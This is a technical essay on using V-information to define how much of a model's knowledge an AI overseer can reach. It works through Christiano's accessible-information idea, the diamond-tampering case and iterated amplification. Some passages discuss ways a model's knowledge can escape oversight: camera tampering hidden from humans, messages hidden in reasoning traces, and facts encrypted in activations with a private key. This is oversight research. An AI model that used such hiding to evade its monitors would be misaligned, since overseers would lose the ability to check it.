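# Usable information as a definition of what an overseer can reach in a model

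## What it means for an overseer to reach what a model knows

Usable information, or V-information, measures how much a predictor with limited abilities can learn about one thing from another. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for machine learning in general. It also bears on the AI safety problem of how people can supervise a model that has learned more than they can check. The overseer may be a person, a team or another model, and may be less capable than the model it supervises. It receives some signal from the model, such as its answer, its written reasoning or its activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), and tries to answer a question about the world from that signal. Only some of what the model has learned reaches the overseer this way, and whether usable information can define which part does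 is an open question.

In 2020, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a case in which a developer trains a model to predict what a woman named Alice will say next. The developer can correct the model by comparing each prediction with what Alice says. Because Alice's thoughts lead to her words, a model that predicts the words well may come to represent the thoughts. The developer would like to know those thoughts too, but cannot train the model to report them in the same way, because nobody has a record of them to check the reports against. Rewarding reports that sound plausible is risky, because a model can earn the reward by producing reports that its trainer wants to hear. Here, saying that a model "knows" a fact means only that its internal computation tracks the fact and its predictions draw on it.

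### Christiano's definition

Christiano counts information as accessible if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that an overseer can check it directly, with the help of other accessible information where necessary. An overseer can check claims about what Alice will do, but not claims about what she is thinking. By randomising the conditions that Alice meets, an overseer can also check, with some probability of error, claims about how she would act under each of them. Claims about conditions that no experiment can create cannot be checked this way.

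The second route is transfer. If the simplest model that supplies some accessible information also supplies other information without added machinery, that other information counts as accessible too. Christiano's example is forecasting. An overseer can train a model to predict what happens over the next minute, hour or day, and if the simplest model that does this well is an accurate physical simulation, the overseer can run the same simulation for a month or a year. He called such transfer "kind of dicey" and did not know whether long-range forecasts are accessible. Alice's thoughts seemed to him a poor candidate. A model that predicts her words may do almost all the computation needed to infer her thoughts, but putting those thoughts into terms a person can follow would take an extra component, which the simplest predictor of her words does not need.

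Accessible information is then the smallest set closed under both routes. The set starts with what the overseer can check unaided. Each round adds whatever the facts already in the set allow the overseer to check, and whatever the simplest models of those facts also provide, until a round adds nothing new. The definition specifies the smallest set because the set of all facts is also closed. This requirement also excludes any two claims that the overseer could check only by assuming each other.

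In Christiano's candidate examples, an overseer can reach what a financial statement shows but perhaps not how much money is really there, and what a computer screen displays but perhaps not whether someone has compromised the computer. The same goes for whether an argument is convincing versus whether it is correct, and whether a machine will break tomorrow versus whether one of its parts has damage that is hard to observe. In each pair, the overseer eventually sees the answer to the first question, while the second is about the underlying facts.

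He offered this as an informal definition that leaves out many nuances. For example, some claims are much harder to check than others, but he asked only whether a claim could be checked even once during training. A reader objected that a model trained on checkable questions might transfer to giving false but credible answers to uncheckable ones, and that an overseer who can't tell whether this has happened gains little even when the model transfers correctly. Christiano replied that the weight of Neptune is accessible only if the model transfers to reporting it correctly. That settles what "accessible" means, but a fact can be accessible in this sense while the overseer has no good reason to trust the model's report of it.

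In the same exchange he sketched a version that he considered more formal but less correct, in which the transfer route uses the simplest function that correctly answers all accessible questions at once. In this version, a smallest closed set may not exist, because each newly accessible fact can change which function is simplest, and the new function may no longer give the additional answers that the old one gave.

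*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives a second case, now the usual illustration, in which a building full of sensors and actuators guards a diamond. A model predicts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search procedure picks sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might end with the diamond gone and a doctored camera still showing it on its pedestal. A model that predicts the doctored footage correctly must have taken the tampering into account, so it knows about the tampering in the sense given above, while the overseer sees only a diamond. The fact that the camera shows something other than what is in the room is easy to state and understand, so its difficulty is not what keeps the overseer from learning it.

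### Why the line matters for iterated amplification

Overseers could try to rely on accessible facts alone. Christiano compared this to running a company entirely on A/B tests of quantities that are easy to measure. Such a company would use up everything it did not measure, from the maintainability of its code to the goodwill of its customers. A better plan is to make the overseer stronger, for example through iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes this method as a loop. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to give these combined answers directly, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work, but later the person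 mostly coordinates. The loop makes progress as long as a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of the person.

In the first tests, models trained by amplification learned five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, almost as quickly as models trained on the true answers. But a hand-written program stood in for the human, and Christiano and colleagues said the results did not show whether people can break down interesting real problems.

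The model learns only from answers that some team of people and assistants produced, so it is never trained on a fact that no team reaches. *Towards formalizing universality* suggests that the method will scale if a big enough team of people can work through reasoning of any complexity, but perhaps not if some effective ways of reasoning are beyond human understanding. By 2020 Christiano expected amplification to eventually run into knowledge that it never produces, because a trained model contains features that are justified only by their track record. Similarly, a programmer may have a reliable hunch that some piece of code will be hard to maintain, but be able to offer little support for it beyond past success. In such a case, a team has no chain of argument to reconstruct. Christiano still thought iterated amplification was the best concrete strategy to scale up at the time, and he expected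 other approaches to alignment to face the same obstacle.

### Measuring information by prediction

Christiano's definition sorts facts into two categories. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, instead measures amounts of information by scoring predictions. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true answer, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and about 3.32 bits if it was 1/10.

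Let the target Y be the answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely. Without any signal, the best a predictor can do is to put 1/2 on each, at a cost of 1 bit. The lowest average log loss that any predictor can achieve is the entropy of the target, H(Y), so the entropy in this example is 1 bit. Now give the predictor a signal Z that matches Y nine times out of ten. The best policy is to put probability 0.9 on whatever Z indicates, which costs 0.152 bits when the signal is right and 3.32 when it is wrong, or 0.469 bits on average. Greater boldness does not pay: a predictor that puts 0.99 on the signal loses 0.677 bits on average, because the tenth case is so expensive. The figure of 0.469 is the conditional entropy H(Y | Z), and mutual information is the improvement that the signal makes possible:

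I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Suppose next that a clerk copies out the signal and gets it wrong one time in ten, at random. The copy matches Y with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its mutual information with Y is only 0.320 bits. A more careful clerk would lose less, but no clerk could push the figure above 0.531 by working on Z alone. This is the data processing inequality. For any function t,

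I(t(Z); Y) ≤ I(Z; Y).

Anyone who can predict Y from t(Z) can predict it equally well from Z by computing t first, so the best loss from Z is never worse than the best loss from t(Z). This proof assumes that the predictor can compute t, however much computation it requires.

### Reversible recodings

If t is reversible, the inequality applies in both directions, so Z and t(Z) have the same mutual information with every target. Suppose a signal consists of two bits, the answer Y and a random bit K. Recode it as K and a bit that is 1 when Y and K differ. Each version can be computed from the other, and both carry 1 bit of mutual information about Y. An overseer who can look at only one bit of the signal could get the answer from the first version by looking at Y, but in the second version each bit on its own is random and independent of the answer.

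Encryption is a practical example of the same situation. Xu and colleagues consider a text and its encrypted form under RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the text, so the two forms have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict. But any actual reader predicts far better from the plain text. Decryption therefore helps the reader, although by the data processing inequality it can't add mutual information.

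Learned representations show the effect without any secret key. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) gave the top halves of images of handwritten digits to a linear classifier, which can do little more than weight its inputs and add them up. It identified about 85% of the digits from the raw pixels. They then recoded the pixels with neural networks that are reversible by construction, so mutual information with the digit stayed the same. Training one network to make the top half of each image easy to match with the bottom half raised the classifier's accuracy above the raw-pixel figure. Training another network of the same design to make the classifier's task as hard as possible brought accuracy well below it. The percentages are for small images and a deliberately weak classifier, but one such pair of recodings is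 enough to show that mutual information does not track what a given reader can extract. The choice of reader matters as much as the coding, since a small nonlinear network identifies about 94% of the digits from the same half-images.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace puzzles of this kind to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computation. Their clearest example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. Someone who has the seed can predict every bit of the string, but an observer without the seed and with only a realistic amount of computing time can predict the next bit of a strong generator hardly better than chance. They also point to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules and a simple training procedure, without human games. By Shannon's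 definition, its network contains almost no information, because it was computed from a short description.

Mutual information is an awkward measure for oversight when what the overseer already has, X, includes the model's whole input. The activations of a fixed, deterministic model are a function of that input, so they add zero mutual information about any target beyond what X provides. By this measure, a doctor who has a scan gains no information from a model that finds a tumour in it.

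### Four demands on a definition

A definition of what an overseer can reach must first of all depend on the overseer. The doctor and the model have the same scan, and the linear classifier and the nonlinear network have the same half-images, but they differ in what they can do with them. Mutual information doesn't meet this requirement, but Christiano's definition does, because it depends on what a particular overseer can check.

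The definition must also allow for degrees. A signal that raises an overseer's confidence in the correct answer from 50% to 90% is informative but doesn't settle the question. Christiano's two categories don't cover this case, although he acknowledged that checking is a matter of degree. Mutual information measures partial information, and its scale of bits is worth keeping.

The quantity must also be measurable from a realistic number of examples. Nobody has a general procedure for finding the simplest model that supplies a given fact, so the transfer route has no test. Mutual information has a formula but is hard to estimate for signals with many dimensions, and activations have thousands. Tschannen and colleagues cite a proof that, without assumptions about the distribution, any reliable lower bound on entropy needs a number of samples exponential in the size of the bound.

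Finally, the definition must agree with the clear cases. Alice's words should count as reachable for someone who can wait and listen, and plain text for someone who can read it. Encrypted text should count as unreachable without the key, however much Shannon information it carries. An overseer who has only the footage from a doctored camera should count as unable to reach the tampering, even though the model had to use information about the tampering to predict the footage.

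## How usable information is defined

Mutual information measures how much a signal can improve the predictions of an observer who can compute anything. Xu and colleagues replace that observer with a fixed set of predictors and measure how much the signal improves the best prediction available within the set. Their measure therefore depends on which predictors the receiver can use, but it still uses Shannon's log loss and his unit, the bit.

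### Predictor families

Let z be a particular value of the signal Z, and y a particular answer to the question Y. A predictor f takes z and returns a probability distribution f[z] over the possible answers, which gives y the probability f[z](y). If z is an inspector's report on a bridge, for example, f[z](safe) might be 0.9. A predictor must also return a distribution when it receives no signal, an empty input written ∅. For most language tasks, an empty string can serve as ∅, according to *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021).

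A predictor family V is a set of such functions, and it represents the ways of using the signal that are open to some agent. V might contain every function that a linear classifier can compute with some choice of weights, or every function that a program can compute within a time limit. Xu and colleagues place one condition on the set, which they call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V ever returns the distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that returns P whatever it receives:

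for every f in V and every P that f can return, some f′ in V has f′[∅] = P and f′[z] = P for all z.

An agent with such a family can always ignore the signal and predict without it. Linear classifiers and most neural networks allow this, because setting the weights on the input to zero makes their prediction constant.

### V-entropy and V-information

The V-entropy of Y is the lowest expected log loss that the family can achieve, with or without the signal:

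H_V(Y | Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[Z](Y)]

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

Here E is the average over the joint distribution of Z and Y, and inf, the infimum, is the lowest value that the losses reach or approach. A plain minimum may not exist, because some families contain predictors that come ever closer to certainty without getting there. The V-information from Z to Y is the difference between the two:

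I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

The two infima may come from different predictors, so the definition compares the family's best performance without the signal to its best performance with it.

An agent's actual predictor may be far from the best in its family. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems whose internal states carry the same 1 bit of V-information about a target, although one system always classifies the target correctly and the other is wrong half the time. V-information is also undefined when both of the losses being subtracted are infinite. For example, a family whose only member always puts probability 1 on "yes" has infinite log loss on a balanced yes-or-no question, with or without the signal.

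### An exact example: exclusive-or

Suppose the signal Z consists of two independent fair bits, Z₁ and Z₂, and Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Anyone who can compute an exclusive-or can learn Y from Z with certainty, so the mutual information between Z and Y is 1 bit.

Take first the family of logistic predictors. Such a predictor computes a score s = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ from some choice of numbers b, w₁ and w₂, and gives the answer 1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A high score thus favours 1 and a low score favours 0. Without a signal, the predictor uses a constant score of its own choosing. The four equally likely cases are:

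| z₁ | z₂ | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | b + w₂ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | b + w₁ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | b + w₁ + w₂ |

In each case, let m be the amount by which the score favours the wrong answer. This is s when y is 0 and −s when y is 1. The log loss is then log₂(1 + e^m). Adding up m over the four rows gives

b − (b + w₂) − (b + w₁) + (b + w₁ + w₂) = 0,

so the average of m is zero for every logistic predictor. Because the curve log₂(1 + e^m) bends upwards, its average over the four cases is at least its value at the average m, which is log₂ 2 = 1. No logistic predictor can therefore get below 1 bit, and the one with all weights at zero gets exactly 1 bit. Since the loss without the signal is also 1 bit, the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0.

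Adding a product term enlarges the family, and the score becomes b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₁z₂. If b = −k, w₁ = w₂ = 2k and w₃ = −4k for some positive k, the score is k when the bits differ and −k when they match. This is correct in all four cases, with a loss of log₂(1 + e^(−k)) in each. The loss is about 0.01 bits at k = 5 and tends to zero as k grows. The infimum is therefore 0, although no member of the family attains it, and the V-information is 1 bit.

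The third variant keeps the logistic family but recodes Z as the pair (Z₁, Z₁ xor Z₂), from which anyone can recover the original bits. A logistic predictor now only has to put a large weight on the second bit, so the V-information is again 1 bit. Mutual information is 1 bit in all three variants, but a logistic overseer can use the signal only in the last. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, describe the general case, in which a representation that encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information with it but little information that linear predictors can use.

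### Two special cases

If V contains every function from signals to distributions, V-information equals mutual information. For a fixed z, a predictor's expected loss is the entropy of Y given z plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of Y given z and the predicted one. This divergence is never negative and is zero when the distributions match. An unrestricted family contains a predictor that returns the true distribution for every z, so its V-entropy is H(Y | Z). By the same argument, its V-entropy without the signal is H(Y).

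The second case links V-information to ordinary regression. Let Y be a number, and let each predictor return a bell curve with variance 1/2, centred on a linear function of the signal, az + b. The density at y is then e^(−(y − az − b)²)/√π, so with natural logarithms the log loss is the squared error plus a constant, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Without the signal, the predictor must use a fixed centre. The best choice is the mean of Y, which gives an average squared error equal to the variance of Y. With the signal, the best predictor is the least-squares line. The constant cancels when we subtract one average loss from the other, so the V-information is the variance that the line explains, R² × Var(Y), where R² is the fraction of variance explained. When Y is a vector, Xu and colleagues get R² times the total variance of its components.

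This case also shows that V-information can exceed mutual information. Suppose Y and Z are jointly Gaussian, Y has variance 4, and R² is 0.5. The V-information is 2 nats, or 2.89 bits, while the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 bits. A predictor's fixed variance of 1/2 is far too small for a target with variance 4, so its loss without the signal is large and the signal can reduce it substantially. If the predictors' variance can also be adjusted, the V-information falls to 0.5 bits. *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) states that V-information is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information.

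Enlarging a family can therefore reduce its V-information. Xu and colleagues prove only that enlarging it never raises either V-entropy. If a family contains the true base rates of the answers as a constant prediction, its loss without the signal is H(Y), the lowest possible. Its loss with the signal is at least H(Y | Z), so its V-information is at most the mutual information. When one such family contains another, the larger has at least as much V-information as the smaller.

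### What optional ignorance guarantees

V-information is never negative. Any f in V makes some prediction P = f[∅] without a signal, and by optional ignorance V contains an f′ that returns P for every z. f′ has the same loss with the signal as f has without it. The family can therefore do at least as well with the signal as without it, so H_V(Y | Z) ≤ H_V(Y).

A signal that is independent of the answer has zero V-information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest proof. For any f in V and any value z, let P = f[z]. Conditioning on z does not change the distribution of Y, so the expected loss of f at z is E[−log₂ P(Y)]. By optional ignorance, V contains a predictor that returns P on the empty input, so this loss is at least H_V(Y). Averaging over z gives H_V(Y | Z) ≥ H_V(Y). The first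 result gives the reverse inequality, so the two entropies are equal.

Both results can fail without the condition. For example, a family might contain a single predictor that assigns 50% to each answer without a signal and 90% to whichever answer the signal indicates. If the question is balanced and the signal is an unrelated coin flip, the predictor loses 0.152 bits half the time and 3.32 bits the other half, or 1.74 bits on average. It loses only 1 bit without the signal, so the information it gets from pure noise would be 1 − 1.74 = −0.74 bits. People sometimes trust a worthless signal in this way, but V-information excludes such errors because it describes the best an agent could do with the signal.

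### Computation can create usable information

The proof of the data processing inequality assumes that the predictor can first apply the function t to the signal, which a restricted family V may not allow. If V contains "apply t, then f" for every f in V, the proof still holds and t(Z) has no more V-information than Z. Logistic predictors cannot compute the exclusive-or recoding, so recoding the signal beforehand raised the V-information from 0 to 1 bit.

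Decryption is the same effect at a realistic scale. Let Z be the RSA-encrypted text from the earlier example, Y a label such as the text's topic, t the decryption algorithm and V a class of functions for processing natural language. Xu and colleagues then have

I_V(t(Z) → Y) > I_V(Z → Y) ≈ 0.

The reader benefits from work by someone else that they could not do themselves. In oversight, the model may do this work.

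Computation can also make data harder to predict. When a pseudorandom generator turns k random bits into n, the Shannon entropy of its output is only k. Finzi and colleagues define a time-bounded entropy using the efficient program that minimizes the sum of its own length and its log loss on the data. The entropy is that program's log loss. For observers limited to polynomial time, they prove that the entropy of the generator's output exceeds n − 2 − nε, where ε is the tiny advantage such an observer can have in telling the output from true randomness. A million bits generated from a short seed therefore have nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy.

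### Usable information has a direction

Mutual information is symmetric, so Z has as much information about Y as Y has about Z, but V-information can be very different in the two directions. The standard example is a one-way function h, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. Formally, some polynomial-time algorithm computes h, but every polynomial-time algorithm given h(z) for a random z has only a negligible chance of finding any input that h maps to h(z). A negligible chance shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial in the length of z. Modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

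If h is a one-way function and V contains all functions computable in polynomial time, a predictor that receives Z can compute h(Z) and predict it with certainty, but no predictor in V can reliably recover Z from h(Z). Xu and colleagues conclude that I_V(Z → h(Z)) is much greater than I_V(h(Z) → Z). This is true of functions that hide most of their input, but the definition of a one-way function only rules out reliably recovering all of it. Suppose h copies 900 of 1,000 input bits unchanged and scrambles the other 100 with a one-to-one function that is hard to invert. Inverting h is as hard as undoing the scrambling, yet anyone can read 900 bits of the input off the output. The V-information is then 1,000 bits from Z to h(Z) and at least 900 bits from h(Z) to Z.

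An overseer has to infer the answer from the signal, which can be harder than predicting the signal from the answer. In Christiano's example, it might be easy to predict Alice's words from a record of her thoughts but hard to work out her thoughts from her words.

### What a signal adds to what the overseer has

An overseer rarely starts from nothing. Let X be what it already has, such as the model's input or its own notes. The conditional V-information of Z is the further improvement that Z makes possible:

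I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z).

This requires predictors with several inputs. Xu and colleagues' empty input becomes unwieldy here, because each combination of missing inputs needs its own condition and the number of combinations doubles with each added input. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead fills every missing input with a constant, such as a vector of zeros. Its version of optional ignorance requires that, if V contains a predictor f, it also contains one that behaves as f would with some inputs held fixed, whatever their actual values. The constant then carries no information, and its value does not matter. Hewitt and colleagues show that, with a single input, their definition gives the same quantities as Xu and colleagues'.

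They also give neural networks with a random, frozen first layer as an example of a family that fails the condition. This layer mixes the inputs before any trainable weight can act on them, so the network may be unable to ignore one input and use only the other. If the first layer is trainable, setting the weights on the unwanted input to zero solves the problem.

Conditional V-information differs from the V-information of Z minus that of X. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation Z that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word X leaves it ambiguous, as with "record", which can be a noun or a verb. Few words are ambiguous, so Z alone predicts part of speech worse than X does, and the difference is negative. The conditional V-information of Z given X is positive, because Z adds the information that X lacks.

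The conditional measure also resolves the case of the doctor who already has the scan. Let X be the two bits from the exclusive-or example. The model computes Z = X₁ xor X₂ and shows it to a logistic overseer. Z again adds no mutual information to X, but the overseer's loss is 1 bit with X alone and 0 with both X and Z, so the conditional V-information is 1 bit.

Hewitt and colleagues prove that I_V(Z → Y | X) is zero if Z is independent of X and Y taken jointly. In Shannon's theory, it is enough that Z and Y are independent given X. This weaker condition does not suffice for restricted families, although Anwar and colleagues state in an appendix that it does. In the example just given, X determines both Z and Y, so they are independent given X, yet Z adds a full bit of usable information. The main proofs in which Anwar and colleagues use this claim concern a ciphertext that is independent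 of everything else, so Hewitt and colleagues' condition holds and the conclusion is correct.

### Measures of success other than log loss

Log loss requires a full probability distribution from every predictor. Anwar and colleagues point out that comparing log-probabilities across language models is brittle and sensitive to differences in style, and that overseers often care about something else, such as accuracy. Their generalised V-information replaces the predictor with a decoder d, which returns a response c of any agreed kind, and replaces log loss with a utility u(y, c), the value of responding c when the truth is y. The best achievable utilities with and without Z are

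U_V(Y | X, Z) = sup over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X, Z])]

U_V(Y | X) = sup over d in V of E[u(Y, d[X])]

where sup, the supremum, is the highest value that the family reaches or approaches. Generalised V-information is the first minus the second. If responses are probability distributions and u is the logarithm of the probability on the true answer, this is ordinary V-information. If responses are answers and u is 1 for a correct one and 0 otherwise, it is the gain in accuracy. The two proofs above carry over with utility in place of log loss, so generalised V-information is never negative, and is zero for an independent signal.

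The choice of utility can decide whether a signal counts as usable at all. In the exclusive-or example with the original two bits, suppose V contains the linear rules, which answer 1 when the score b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The rule "answer 1 if either bit is 1" is right in three cases out of four, and no linear rule is right in all four. Accuracy without the signal is at most 50%, so the signal raises it by 25 percentage points. Under log loss, however, the same signal provides 0 bits of usable information to logistic predictors, which use the same scores. If the score favours the right answer by 1 in three cases, it must favour the wrong answer by 3 in the fourth. That predictor's average log loss is 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for ignoring the signal.

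Conversely, a signal can carry information without improving accuracy. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain a serious fault, and that a warning light comes on for 20% of the answers. The chance of a fault is 40% when the light is on and 2.5% when it is off. For an unrestricted family, the light carries 0.14 bits about whether there is a fault, but it adds nothing to accuracy because "no fault" is the better guess even when the light is on. Suppose also that a missed fault loses 5 units of utility and a false alarm loses 1. Without the light, the best policy is never to raise the alarm, which gives an average loss of 0.5 units per answer. Raising the alarm whenever the light is on reduces the loss to 0.22, so the light is worth 0.28 units per answer under this utility. An overseer who has to decide which answers to re-examine would want a utility like this one, which penalizes missed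 faults more than false alarms.

### Adding up signals and adding up targets

An overseer may receive several signals one after another, say an answer Z₁ and then a reasoning trace Z₂. If one family covers all the inputs, the gains add up:

I_V((Z₁, Z₂) → Y | X) = I_V(Z₁ → Y | X) + I_V(Z₂ → Y | X, Z₁).

The right-hand side expands to H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z₁) + H_V(Y | X, Z₁) − H_V(Y | X, Z₁, Z₂), and the middle terms cancel. They cancel for any utility, and by optional ignorance no step is negative. Changing the order of the signals can change each signal's share but not the total. With the exclusive-or and a product term, the first bit is worth 0 and the second is worth 1 bit, in either order.

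Shannon's theory has a similar rule for a question with two parts, A and B: the entropy of the pair is H(A) + H(B | A). For V-entropy, the rule holds only under an assumption about the predictors. Predicting the pair takes a family of joint predictors, and a family for A and a family for B do not determine what this joint family is. Suppose it consists of all products f[z](a) × g[z, a](b), with f and g chosen freely from their own families. The log loss of a product is the sum of the two log losses, and since the choices of f and g are independent, the lowest sum is the sum of the lowest values. The chain rule then holds for V-entropy, and subtracting the versions with and without the signal gives

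I_V(Z → (A, B)) = I_V(Z → A) + I_V(Z → B | A).

Other joint families break the rule in either direction. If f and g share parameters, as when a language model predicts one word after another with the same weights, the best setting for A may not be the best for B, and the joint loss can be higher than the sum. The joint loss can also be lower. Let A be two fair bits and B their exclusive-or. Logistic predictors need 2 bits for A and, given A, another 1 bit for B, for a total of 3 bits. But a joint predictor that puts 1/4 on each of the four possible combinations has a loss of 2 bits. Finzi and colleagues note a similar failure for their time-bounded entropy, where the entropy of a pair minus that of one part need not equal the conditional entropy of the other. Cryptographers met the problem earlier. They often rely on a "leakage chain rule", under which leaking a few bits lowers the entropy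 of a secret by roughly that many bits at most. According to *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* (2013), this rule is provable for restricted kinds of computational entropy but false in general.

The order of the parts can also matter. Let A be a random string of n bits and B = h(A), where h is one-way and one-to-one. A polynomial-time predictor that takes A first loses n bits on A and nothing on B. If it takes B first, it loses n bits on B and then still has to predict A, which it can't do reliably. Finzi and colleagues cite the milder case of language models, which learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although the Shannon entropy is the same both ways. Anyone who measures usable information about a question with several parts therefore has to specify either a family of predictors for the whole answer or the order in which the predictor takes the parts.

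## Choosing a predictor family to stand for the overseer

Christiano asked what part of a model's knowledge an overseer can reach. Usable information measures this in bits, once someone has specified the family of predictors the overseer can use, V_O. For an overseer who already has X, the proposal is to measure how accessible the answer Y is from the signal Z by I_{V_O}(Z → Y | X), the conditional V-information computed with V_O.

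If a yes-or-no question is at even odds given X, a value of 1 bit means that the best predictor in V_O can determine the answer in every case when it has the signal. A value of 0 means that the signal does not improve its predictions. The closest published work to this proposal is by Anwar and colleagues, who assign a family to each of two agents and let the families differ in keys, prior knowledge or computing resources. But they study messages hidden in a model's reasoning and do not ask in general which family represents an overseer.

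A good V_O would pass four tests. It would be a definite set of functions. Its best member would be possible to find, at least approximately, because usable information describes what that member achieves. It would allow optional ignorance, because otherwise a worthless signal can get a nonzero score. It would also agree with the clear cases, such as encrypted text. Each of the five candidates below fails at least one test.

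### All polynomial-time algorithms

Cryptographers needed a family of this kind to define what an eavesdropper can do. They usually choose all algorithms whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input, and they use computational entropy to measure what such algorithms miss. Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007), in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*, describe the conditional form as how random something appears to a computationally limited observer who has correlated information. For an overseer, the correlated information is the signal.

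Pseudoentropy, a common version, compares the answer with a random substitute. The answer Y has k bits of pseudoentropy given Z if some substitute Y′ has k bits of true entropy given Z, and no efficient test can tell (Z, Y) from (Z, Y′). For example, when a yes-or-no answer is encrypted with a public key, the ciphertext and the key together determine the answer, so its true entropy given both is 0. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient test can tell the real answer from a fresh coin flip, so its pseudoentropy is 1 bit.

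For short answers, pseudoentropy equals V-entropy up to a negligible error. This follows from a theorem of Vadhan and Zheng, which *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) states for answers whose length grows no faster than the logarithm of the signal's length. The pseudoentropy of Y given Z exceeds the true entropy H(Y | Z) by at least k bits exactly when every efficient predictor is at least k bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence away from the true distribution. That divergence is the predictor's expected log loss minus H(Y | Z), so the pseudoentropy matches the lowest expected log loss of any efficient predictor, which is the V-entropy. In the encrypted example both are 1 bit. The loss without the ciphertext is also 1 bit, so the ciphertext carries no usable information.

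Hu and Vadhan also show that the same prediction is the best efficient one under several measures of success, including log loss and accuracy. A signal that improves an efficient predictor's accuracy therefore always carries some usable information in bits. Logistic predictors lacked this property in the exclusive-or example because they cannot assign suitable probabilities to the outputs of a linear rule. An efficient algorithm can assign probability 2/3 to "the bits differ" when at least one bit is 1, and probability 1 to "the bits match" when both are 0. Its loss is 0.69 bits, and the signal carries 0.31 bits of usable information.

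The restriction to short answers matters, as factoring shows. Let Z be the product of two large primes and Y the primes themselves. If factoring is hard, no efficient predictor can find Y from Z, but an efficient test can distinguish Y from random values by multiplying the primes and comparing the result with Z. *A Convex Analysis Approach to Computational Entropy* accordingly treats unpredictability and indistinguishability as separate approaches, alongside a third based on compression. Usable information measures how well an overseer can find the answer, so an overseer who can only recognise a correct answer gains nothing by this measure until the signal includes a candidate to check.

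The polynomial-time family, used as a model of an overseer, allows optional ignorance because an algorithm can discard its input. But polynomial time is defined over a sequence of ever larger problems, while a real model's activations have one fixed size. With inputs of a single size, a lookup table with an entry for every possible input counts as efficient, however large it is. For a single model, the family therefore contains every function, and usable information equals mutual information.

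Even for growing problems, the best member of the family may be impossible to find. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, apply pseudoentropy to systems that produce text one token at a time. They point out that one can choose the circuits in their theorem with full knowledge of the target distribution, independently of any learning algorithm. A large gap between pseudoentropy and true entropy is therefore a limit that no training can overcome, while a small gap means that a good predictor exists, though training might never find it.

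For this reason, the family overstates what an overseer can reach in a model with a private code. Cryptographic definitions draw the secret key at random, so no predictor fixed in advance can contain it. A trained model's encoding, however, stays the same from one input to the next. Suppose the model encrypts a fact in its activations with a single 256-bit key. The program that decrypts with this key is short and fast, so it belongs to the family and the fact counts as fully accessible, even though an overseer who had to search for the key would face 2^256 possibilities.

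### Programs and circuits of a fixed size

An explicit limit avoids the trouble with problems that grow in size. *Condensed Unpredictability* (2015) defines HILL entropy, a pseudoentropy based on the probability of the best guess, in terms of the size s of the testing circuits and the advantage ε they are allowed. The entropy can fall as s grows, because a more powerful observer can tell more of the apparent randomness from true randomness.

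V_O could also be the set of all circuits with at most s gates. For inputs of a fixed size, this set is well defined and finite, so it has a best member. It also satisfies optional ignorance, because fixing a circuit's input to a value z gives a circuit that is no larger and always returns what the original returned for z.

Finding the best member is much harder, since there are more than 10^7,000 ways to connect just 1,000 two-input gates to a signal of 1,000 bits. The private code still counts as accessible, because a circuit can have the key built in without adding to its size. Circuit size is also a poor guide to what people find difficult. People recognise a friend's face without effort, although a circuit that does this has to be very large. Hardly anyone could do in their head some of the arithmetic that a few thousand gates can do.

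Finzi and colleagues charge for the length of the program too. Their time-bounded entropy, described earlier, is the log loss on a dataset D of the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

among all programs P that run within T steps, where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P* itself, S_T(D) = |P*|, is what they call epiplexity. Time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable at a given computing budget, and epiplexity is how much structure there is to learn.

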